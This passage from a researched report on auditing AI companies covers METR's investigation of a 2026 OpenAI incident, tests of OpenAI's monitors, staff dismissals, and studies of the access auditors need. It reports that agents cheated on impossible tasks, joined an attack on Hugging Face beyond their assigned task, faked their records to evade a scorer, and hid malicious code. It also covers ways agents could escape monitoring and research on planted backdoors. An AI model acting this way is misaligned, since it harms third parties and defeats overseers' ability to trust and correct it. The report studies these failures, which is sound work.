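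Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, checked their code before they ran, and reviewed the suspected cases of cheating. The 39 cases are the ones that an automated monitor flagged and Opus 4.8 then judged to be cheating in its own work. A review by the same model is poor evidence that there were few others, for the reasons in the table above. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could do worse.

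The better safeguards in the study did not depend on Claude's judgement. The operating system blocked Claude from accessing the hidden test data, and some tests scored answers with fixed rules. These safeguards can fail too, but probably not for the same reasons as an AI reviewer, so they add more protection than another copy of Claude would.

In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues also had a different model, Claude Sonnet 5, create training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, close to the released version's 72%. If companies adopt this approach, a fault in one model's judgement could affect both the training and the testing of the next.

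### How much people still have to read

People can keep an independent check without reading everything by auditing a random sample of the work that automated checks have passed. *Counting the Bandages* recommends that before a company stops reviewing a type of work, people complete about 3/q audits in a row without finding an error, where q is the acceptable error rate. If the true error rate were q, the chance of n clean audits in a row would be (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when n reaches 3/q.

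For an acceptable error rate of 1%, a company would need 300 audits that find no errors, which most companies could manage. For a serious fault that must not occur more than once in 10,000 cases, it would need 30,000, which is again more work than people can read. It would also have to repeat the audits when the model or the type of work changed. An audit counts only if the person looks for errors, and a company can't establish that from silent approvals, which now make up most of the human reviews in He and colleagues' study.

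## How an institution loses contact with outside experts

A company's own staff can audit a sample of its models' work, but the company controls their pay and promotion. An outside expert can reach an unwelcome conclusion without risking a career there, though the expert may still hope to be invited back.

Outsiders also bring different methods. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The team found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because of the product's other defences. When the team combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI credits the team's knowledge of both conventional hacking and AI agents.

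An outsider can also tell the public what insiders already know. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from twenty Democratic members of Congress. Relying on The New York Times, the members wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before a serious breach in July 2026, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the letter, the executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in its reply to an earlier congressional letter.

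A company can lose this outside help by withdrawing access, as social media platforms did to academics, or by ending a contract, as the Post Office did with Second Sight. It can also lose this help while the experts still have their passes and contracts, if the staff they need to talk to are forbidden or afraid to speak.

### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that it had meant to isolate found a way to message one another. About 700 of them then helped break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

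OpenAI let outsiders examine the records. Two people from METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices in late July and August. METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

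The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one. OpenAI's own conduct, including its safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes, was largely out of scope.

About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident, so the investigators could not query it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data.

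OpenAI also had a redaction right, the contractual power to remove material from an assessor's report before publication. METR could describe the broad scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove anything else that was not already public. OpenAI cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. It also limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private report had more than a hundred. METR could still tell readers whether anything important was missing, and it stated that nothing was, apart from the omissions it noted in the report.

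Even so, the investigators found that many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and had looked for ways to cheat. The agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned task. They also worked on falsifying their own records, because they assumed the scorer would read them for signs of cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. About 7% of the records contained faked entries, though all the fakes the investigators found were small experiments.

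The investigators also got OpenAI to supply better evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 records, some of which they already had. It selected these with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and they substantially revised their report.

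The investigation's main weakness was its reliance on AI. Nobody could read that many records in six days, so the team delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. That created a risk of shared failure, in which one fault defeats two checks because both depend on the same thing. METR found that Sol often sided with the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

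METR also disclosed that its investigators knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though METR stands by its conclusions. An expert appointed by a court would have less reason to worry about this, because the company could not refuse to admit the next expert.

Before the investigation, according to The Decoder, METR had called for independent researchers to look for root causes, such as whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and to assess whether the developer's countermeasures would work. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. None of the seven questions covered these points, so the public has an independent account of what the agents did, but not of how OpenAI came to train agents that would do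 it.

### Testing OpenAI's monitors

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood also tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. Each sent one researcher as an embedded assessor, an outside expert who works inside an AI company. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI had them accompanied on site and gave them devices they could not take off the premises.

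METR and Redwood found several weaknesses, including ways in which agents might escape monitoring or exceed their permissions. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Their findings describe the system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked.

OpenAI has since claimed a large improvement. According to Constantin, it said on 29 October that its new monitors had flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. That is encouraging, but a replay of a known incident is an easier test than a new one, because the people improving the monitors already know what went wrong.

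OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI again had the right to redact, and this time METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had removed. Readers of this summary can't see roughly where important material is missing, as readers of the Hugging Face report can. The two groups said they expected more transparency in future.

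### Three dismissals

Between the exercise and the publication of its results, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Two of the three had helped investigate the hack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

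The dismissals followed a suspected leak. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI's security team suspected the three of leaking details of the company's model designs to Greenblatt and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had set their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. About a week later OpenAI called all three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

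All three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job" (*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, The Indian Express, 2026). Balesni says he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared.

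Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had opened one sensitive message by mistake, reported it immediately, and asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

Korbak and Balesni believe that OpenAI fired them for their safety work. Both had argued for keeping models' reasoning readable, and Balesni had helped write a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide it. In an open letter, they and a third person said they had communicated with outsiders in discussion with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

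OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns. In a statement on 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. It has since said that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason.

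The two sides agree on more than their statements suggest. Korbak says he used both Signal and OpenAI's own messaging system to communicate with Greenblatt, and he defends disappearing messages as a basic security practice. Nobody disputes that dealing with METR was part of his job. It is still unknown whether the three mishandled any sensitive information, what it was, and whether any of it left the company. The deleted messages make this harder to settle because neither side can use them to show whether there was a leak.

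OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a fair reason not to publish its evidence, but it does not explain why, according to the researchers, OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. In their letter of 29 October, the members of Congress asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to fire them. They asked for answers by 13 November and a promise that OpenAI would not fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Outsiders cannot tell from the public evidence whether OpenAI was punishing a leak or getting rid of critics.

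### Why colleagues may stop talking

Even if OpenAI is right that the three gave away secrets it had good reason to protect, their colleagues don't know which secrets those were or which conversations went too far. They know that OpenAI fired its main contact with METR, and that he says it was for talking to METR. If METR then asks an engineer a question, she gains little by answering fully and might lose her job, so she gives a short answer or sends the question to a lawyer. This can happen even if OpenAI wants its staff to cooperate.

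METR's investigators spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers, partly to find out how the company had put together the data METR was using. If staff had answered only the exact question asked, the investigators might not have learned that their first set of records was incomplete.

Some evidence suggests that employees are already afraid, but it comes from the people OpenAI fired. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang said she worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI says that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. This kind of fear is hard to measure because frightened employees are unlikely to tell a reporter about it.

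Employees may also remember that OpenAI had already fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help regardless of who is right about the dismissals, because staff would know what they could safely discuss and OpenAI could more easily justify firing someone who broke them.

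OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it. He thinks the company must now make some sacrifice to show staff that talking to outsiders won't harm their careers. He also accepts that OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't easily share.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), however, OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR and three other outside assessors, though one of them, Apollo Research, cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

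### How social media platforms shut researchers out

Social media companies cut off outside experts on a much larger scale, mostly without firing anyone. For years academics studied these platforms through application programming interfaces, which let a researcher's software request posts in bulk. Twitter gave approved academics up to 10 million posts a month for free. In 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company, it ended free access on that scale, and its packages for large customers reportedly started at $42,000 a month. The same year Reddit cut off Pushshift, an archive of its posts that many academics relied on. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to see how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram, and replaced it with one open to fewer people.

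In 2025 Florian Burnat and Brittany Davidson compared the access that X (formerly Twitter), Reddit, TikTok and Meta gave outsiders with what European law requires. They found that outsiders could not independently check how the platforms moderated content or which posts their algorithms promoted. They called this an "accountability paradox" because the platforms were restricting independent oversight while relying more heavily on AI.

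The pattern is real, but it doesn't show that platforms closed their APIs to avoid scrutiny. AI companies were using the same APIs to collect training data, and Reddit's chief executive said in 2023 that he saw no need to give such valuable data to some of the world's largest companies for free. Academics lost the data whatever the motive, though the policy that shut them out may have been aimed at richer customers.

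The European Union's answer is Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which gives researchers a legal route to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who meet certain conditions can get data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and share counts. Researchers at universities and similar bodies can also apply for internal data if they are studying serious risks to society. A national regulator vets these applicants and, if it approves a request, orders the platform to provide the data.

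A platform can ask the regulator to change the request only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing the data would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation through negotiation, whereas a platform subject to Article 40 has to persuade a public authority to change the request.

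Enforcement has been slow. The European Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later for three breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to request public data. Researchers could not apply for internal data until the end of that month, when the detailed rules took effect. A study of an election can lose much of its value in two years, because by then the posts may have disappeared and the platform may have changed its algorithm.

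Article 40 would not have helped METR either, because it covers the risks of large online services, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

### When limits on contact are reasonable

AI companies, like the suppliers of scoring software, have secrets worth protecting. The Straits Times reports that they fear evaluators working inside them could take proprietary information to rivals. Spying is also a concern, and The Free Press Journal mentions the recent arrest of a man accused of bugging an OpenAI meeting room.

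This is a good reason to withhold particular information. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's. According to Hindustan Times, it told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. An Anthropic employee can tell from this what to leave out and speak freely about the rest. If OpenAI did tell Balesni that he was speaking too much to outsiders, his colleagues could not tell from that which subjects to avoid.

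Security is usually a better reason to delay publishing findings than to withhold them permanently. If METR and Redwood had published every detail of the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring before OpenAI fixed them, attackers could have exploited those weaknesses. A detailed description might also end up in the training data of later models, so some details may need to stay private even after the repair. But a public report can leave out how to exploit the weaknesses and still cover how serious they were and whether anyone independent has checked the repairs.

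Privacy matters most when the data comes from ordinary users. In the 2010s the academic Aleksandr Kogan used a personality quiz to collect information on as many as 87 million Facebook users, and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Most of those users had never taken the quiz. Platforms can reasonably cite this case to justify restricting researchers.

Companies can also use privacy as an excuse. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with volunteers who had agreed to share the adverts they saw. Facebook said it had to protect users' privacy under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator. A senior FTC official replied that the settlement did not bar Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research. Privacy was probably a smaller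 concern with the records METR read at OpenAI, because they came from agents in a test, not from customers' conversations.

Employees need privacy too. An engineer may speak more openly to an assessor who promises not to quote her, and a rule against publishing what staff say can protect her from her employer. But if only the employer can lift the rule, it can also stop her from being heard when she wants to speak publicly.

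## How much access an audit needs

When a company admits outside experts, the access it gives them limits what they can establish. Sending a model questions and reading the answers may be enough to show that it treats men and women differently. But this method can't show that the model will never help someone attack a power grid, because nobody can try every question.

### What each level of access can tell an auditor

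With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. She can learn what the system does in the cases she tries, which is sometimes all she needs. In the benefits case, an expert could resubmit the claimant's record with one adult in the flat instead of two. The score would fall from 86 to 55, and the tribunal would know why the claimant lost her benefit without anyone examining the model's internals.

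The next level adds output probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. When a model refuses a dangerous request, an auditor who can read these probabilities may see that it had only a 60% chance of starting a refusal, so the same request could well succeed on another try. She could also learn this by asking many times, but reading the probabilities is quicker.

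Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. Auditors can train a probe, a small separate model, to recognise patterns in them. Probes can help with questions that auditors can't answer from the network's output alone, such as whether a model that calls a statement true has internally represented it as false.

With access to the weights, an auditor can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change to an input would change the output, and use them to search for inputs that defeat the model's safeguards. She can fine-tune the model too. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of that training. Fine-tuning therefore helps to show what a thief, or a customer with permission to change the model, could do with it.

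Other evidence lies outside the model, in training data, design documents, logs, the company's own test results and what its staff know. Auditors need this evidence to find out why a system behaves as it does and whether the company acted responsibly. For example, testing the Horizon software could not have shown what the Post Office's lawyers had failed to tell its board.

White-box access is the ability to read a model's internal workings, such as its weights and activations, and grey-box access is a limited version of it. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classes fine-tuning as white-box, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts ordinary fine-tuning under grey-box. An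 audit report should therefore list what the auditor was able to do with the model.

### The argument against relying on black-box tests

In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. When they wrote, the publicly known outside audits of the leading proprietary models had been black-box, with little supplementary documentation.

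Their main objection is that black-box tests can reveal a fault but can't establish that there is none. Suppose a model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. If the phrase is five words long and each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities. An auditor who tested a million of them every second would need about three million years to try them all. She might find the phrase by luck, but failing to find it would be very weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

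Black-box tests also examine the system as a whole, so they may not show whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter that blocks certain requests. This matters because someone could steal the model without the filter. A company that knows the test questions can also correct its system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking a language model to explain an answer doesn't solve these problems, because the explanation often doesn't match how the model reached the answer.

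Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that panders to its users' politics. Black-box tests can collect conversations in which it doesn't pander. An auditor who can read activations could try to train a classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier failed, that would be better evidence than the conversations that the model won't adjust its answers to the user's politics. But one classifier may miss information that a better one would find, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

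Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. They favor this kind of access because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice, the same method works on any kind of model, and the company has to reveal less than it would with deeper access. They leave open when an auditor needs more. Their position is compatible with the case against relying on black-box tests alone. The harder problem is determining which audits need deeper access and how much it improves them.

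### Searching for planted faults

Researchers can test how much access an audit needs by planting a fault in a model and seeing who finds it. In a 2025 auditing game, Samuel Marks and colleagues had teams search a language model for a hidden objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only send it queries did not.

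This supports the case for deeper access, but the successful team had both the training data and access to the model's internals. If the crucial clue was in the training data, the game gives little evidence about whether reading a model's internals helps. A single team's failure could also be due to its skill or luck.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with less favourable results for white-box methods. They planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country, in versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. They used four methods to plant each behaviour, producing 56 models, and trained every model not to confess. An AI investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

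With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second AI model wrote varied opening passages, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped with some models and did little for others. One of these, meant to make the model more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

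The investigator was part of the problem. It ignored useful clues from some tools, confused them with noise or failed to turn them into a theory, so a human specialist might have got more out of those tools. Success also varied widely around the 58% figure. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confessing. These models are probably the better stand-ins for a model that is good at hiding its faults.

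### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues used probes as simulated auditors to ask whether more data or computing power can compensate for limited access. At the lowest level of access, the probes received only the model's answer. The next level added the raw scores or probabilities behind the answer, and further levels added the activations of the model's hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting from the output end. The researchers measured data by the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power by the size of the probe.

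On each of three tasks, they trained and tested probes with every combination of the three resources and looked for combinations that performed equally well. If a probe with many queries and no access to internals does as well as one with few queries and access to several hidden layers, an auditor could make up for less of one resource with more of the other.

#### Measuring unfair treatment

In the fairness task, a probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers for this task so that they would know the correct answer for each. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

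This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. Suppose the benefits agency's model flags 12% of single parents and 7% of other claimants. If an auditor tests n people from each group, the standard error of her estimate, which is roughly how far off she should expect to be, is:

√[(0.12 × 0.88 + 0.07 × 0.93) / n]

Suppose an auditor is looking for a five-point gap between two groups of claimants. With 50 people from each group, the sampling error is about six percentage points, which is larger than the gap. With 5,000 from each, it is about 0.6 points. The larger sample would help her far more than access to the model's activations.

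#### Catching a developer who fakes the answers

That auditor assumes each answer is the model's real response to the query. In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. The substitute was always the opposite of the true prediction, but it looked normal because it came from a similar case and the model was about equally confident in it.

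Goyal and colleagues measured success with a score called AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen faked answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

A probe given only the predictions scored about 0.50, however much data or computing power it had. On average, access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05, so even a probe with all of this access averaged only about 0.7. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it retained traces of what the developer had actually fed into the model.

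A supplier that wanted to mislead the tribunal's expert could use the same trick and return another claimant's score. It might also fake the activations, though that would be harder to do convincingly. The expert could partly protect herself by comparing the scores she was given with those the agency had already received for real claimants.

#### Detecting lies

For the lie-detection task, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked each model whether a statement was true, and the model had separate instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

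| Transcripts | Hidden layers | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | None | 0.90 |
| 100 | One | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | One | 0.98 |

Adding one hidden layer therefore helped slightly more than using thirty times as many transcripts. After the first, each extra layer added 0.01 or less to the score on average. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. A company that refuses to reveal everything might still agree to share one layer, and for this task the auditor would lose little. But the results varied by model. Probes that read only the reply scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, and deeper layers kept helping only on Mistral.

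A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 may also be less useful in practice than it sounds. It could catch 90% of lies while wrongly flagging 5% of honest replies. If 10 replies in 10,000 are lies, that probe will flag 9 of them along with about 500 honest ones, and someone will have to check them all.

The probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. With all the data and all the layers, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they had trained on, but only 0.67 on others. On one of these, where the model answers differently under pressure than in neutral conditions, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 after training on 3,000 transcripts, no better than guessing. Extra transcripts usually made the probes that had access to hidden layers slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that these probes may have learned to recognise signs of an instruction to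 deceive, which would not help with a model that lies for another reason.

A real auditor would have this problem too. She can train a probe on lies somebody has already identified, but she most needs to find the ones nobody has noticed.

#### How far the results apply

The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks were tiny and had only five inputs. The language models were much larger, but anyone can download them, and the lies came from a benchmark. The simulated auditors could not follow up a suspicion, read a memo or interview an engineer. Goyal and colleagues did not test access to weights or training data, and they note that better audit methods might achieve more with the same resources.

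Their results also don't refute the argument against relying on black-box tests, because none of the tasks involved searching for a backdoor or a rare dangerous ability. Charnock and colleagues argue that even complete documentation can't replace white-box access for finding backdoors. More data can replace access when the outputs already contain the answer, as they do for a fairness gap, but it helps much less when the fault rarely appears in them.

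### What an audit entitles a reader to believe

Most people who rely on an audit will read only its conclusion. An auditor could write "we found no serious problems" after a week of chatting with a model or after a year inside the company. Two proposals from January 2026 would grade audits so that readers could tell such audits apart.

Charnock and colleagues grade the access that evaluators get when they test a model for dangerous abilities, including access to the model, information about it and the time allowed. At the lowest level, AL1, evaluators have black-box access to several versions of the model, including one not trained to refuse harmful requests, and can read the model's chain of thought. If they find nothing, a reader may conclude that the model has no obvious dangerous ability. AL2 adds output probabilities, fine-tuning and details of the company's own tests, so a clean result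 is better evidence that the model lacks the ability and isn't just refusing to use it. AL3 adds activations, gradients, a breakdown of the training data and the company's full internal reports. This gives the strongest evidence because evaluators can look for abilities that don't show up in the outputs and check the company's claims against its records.

All three levels require at least 20 working days, the period described as appropriate for most evaluations in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. The code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and the three levels are partly an attempt to do so. Charnock and colleagues think AI companies could already offer AL2. They knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

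*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits of whole companies, on the grounds that a safe model doesn't show that the company is safe. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident an auditor can be.

| Level | Typical time and access | A conclusion it could support | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; black-box access, output scores and some internal information | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | The danger takes more skill to bring out, or the company's statements are false |
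| AAL-2 | Months; grey-box access, internal records and interviews | The company followed its own release rules for this model | There are problems outside the sample, or secret systems |
| AAL-3 | Years; white-box access and continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Someone has compromised the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | The company is obeying an agreed restriction, even if it is trying to cheat | Someone has invented a new method of evasion |

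The main difference between the levels is how far the reader has to trust the company. An AAL-1 audit largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. An AAL-1 audit of the Post Office might have accepted its claim that Fujitsu's error log was irrelevant. At AAL-2 the auditors check documents and decisions, but they still assume that the company isn't deliberately deceiving them. Only AAL-4 is meant to satisfy a reader who thinks the company would deceive the auditors if it could.

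Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. METR had six days at OpenAI, less than even an AAL-1 audit is meant to take, and could not query the main model during that time.

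Both scales are expert proposals, and nobody has yet shown that audits at the higher levels find more faults. Several people who drew up the AALs work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more extensive audits. Stephen Casper helped write both proposals and the 2024 paper against relying on black-box audits.

A single grade for access can also mislead, because the access that matters depends on the claim being tested. A black-box audit with 10,000 test cases may measure a fairness gap more reliably than a white-box audit with 100. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their access and methods, and doing so separately for each conclusion would help.

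### Protecting the model from its auditors

Deeper access gives auditors more to steal or leak. A thief with the weights could run the model without its safeguards. An outsider without the weights can use output probabilities to work out details such as the model's size, and may be able to reconstruct some of the weights from activations and gradients. Auditors who work for several companies may carry ideas from one to another without meaning to.

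Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a rival, because AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers. This is a good answer to the claim that auditors are uniquely dangerous, but it is less reassuring about espionage, since spies could target each additional person with access.

#### Working on the company's premises

The simplest precaution is to have auditors work at the company's offices, on its machines, so that the model's weights never leave the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects nuclear sites in person, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. AI companies could also divide the work so that no single auditor sees everything, a practice that Brundage and colleagues note is common in other industries.

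Auditors have to travel and spend time on this, and the company has to provide people to supervise them and answer their questions. It can also let the company watch the tests. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that protection for evaluators has received too little attention. If a developer sees the test questions, it can train its next model to pass, and the evaluators will need new questions.

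#### Staged access

Auditors can also work remotely through an interface that runs their analyses on the model but doesn't let them copy it. In one version that Casper and colleagues describe, auditors develop their tests on a mock model that they can fully access. The company then runs the finished tests on the real model and returns the results.

Auditors can write tests using a mock model and submit them for the company to run on the real one. This protects the weights better than handing over a copy, but it slows investigation. An auditor who gets a strange result can't look for the cause in the mock model, because it won't have the same fault, so she has to write and submit another test. The company also has to check what each test returns, since some combinations of internal data would let her reconstruct the weights. It could use this check as an excuse to block an awkward test, so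 Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes about particular requests.

#### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer whose hardware is designed to keep even the machine's operator from seeing what is inside. Before the company puts in its model and the evaluators put in their questions, both can check a signed record of exactly which software the enclave is running.

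*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial by the non-profit OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of public data, so there was nothing secret to protect. The process took 28 minutes, but the computer needed little more than one. The participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run, although they were all on the same call.

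In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test on its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran unpublished prompts on the model without being able to see its weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say this ends a trade-off in which one side always had to expose its secrets.

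The enclave test was an advance for confidential testing, but the evaluators still only sent prompts and read responses, which is black-box access. The enclave also ran in Google's own cloud. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that enclaves need better protection against people with unsupervised physical access to the chips, and the owner of a data centre has that access.

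Estimates of how much an enclave adds to an audit's cost and running time vary widely because researchers have measured different machines. *Attestable Audits* (2025) reports that using an enclave on ordinary processors doubled the cost. Running the tests without graphics chips had a larger effect, making them about 22 times as expensive and 100 times slower. Enclaves on newer graphics chips avoid most of this, and Trask and colleagues estimate that they reduce speed by less than 5%.

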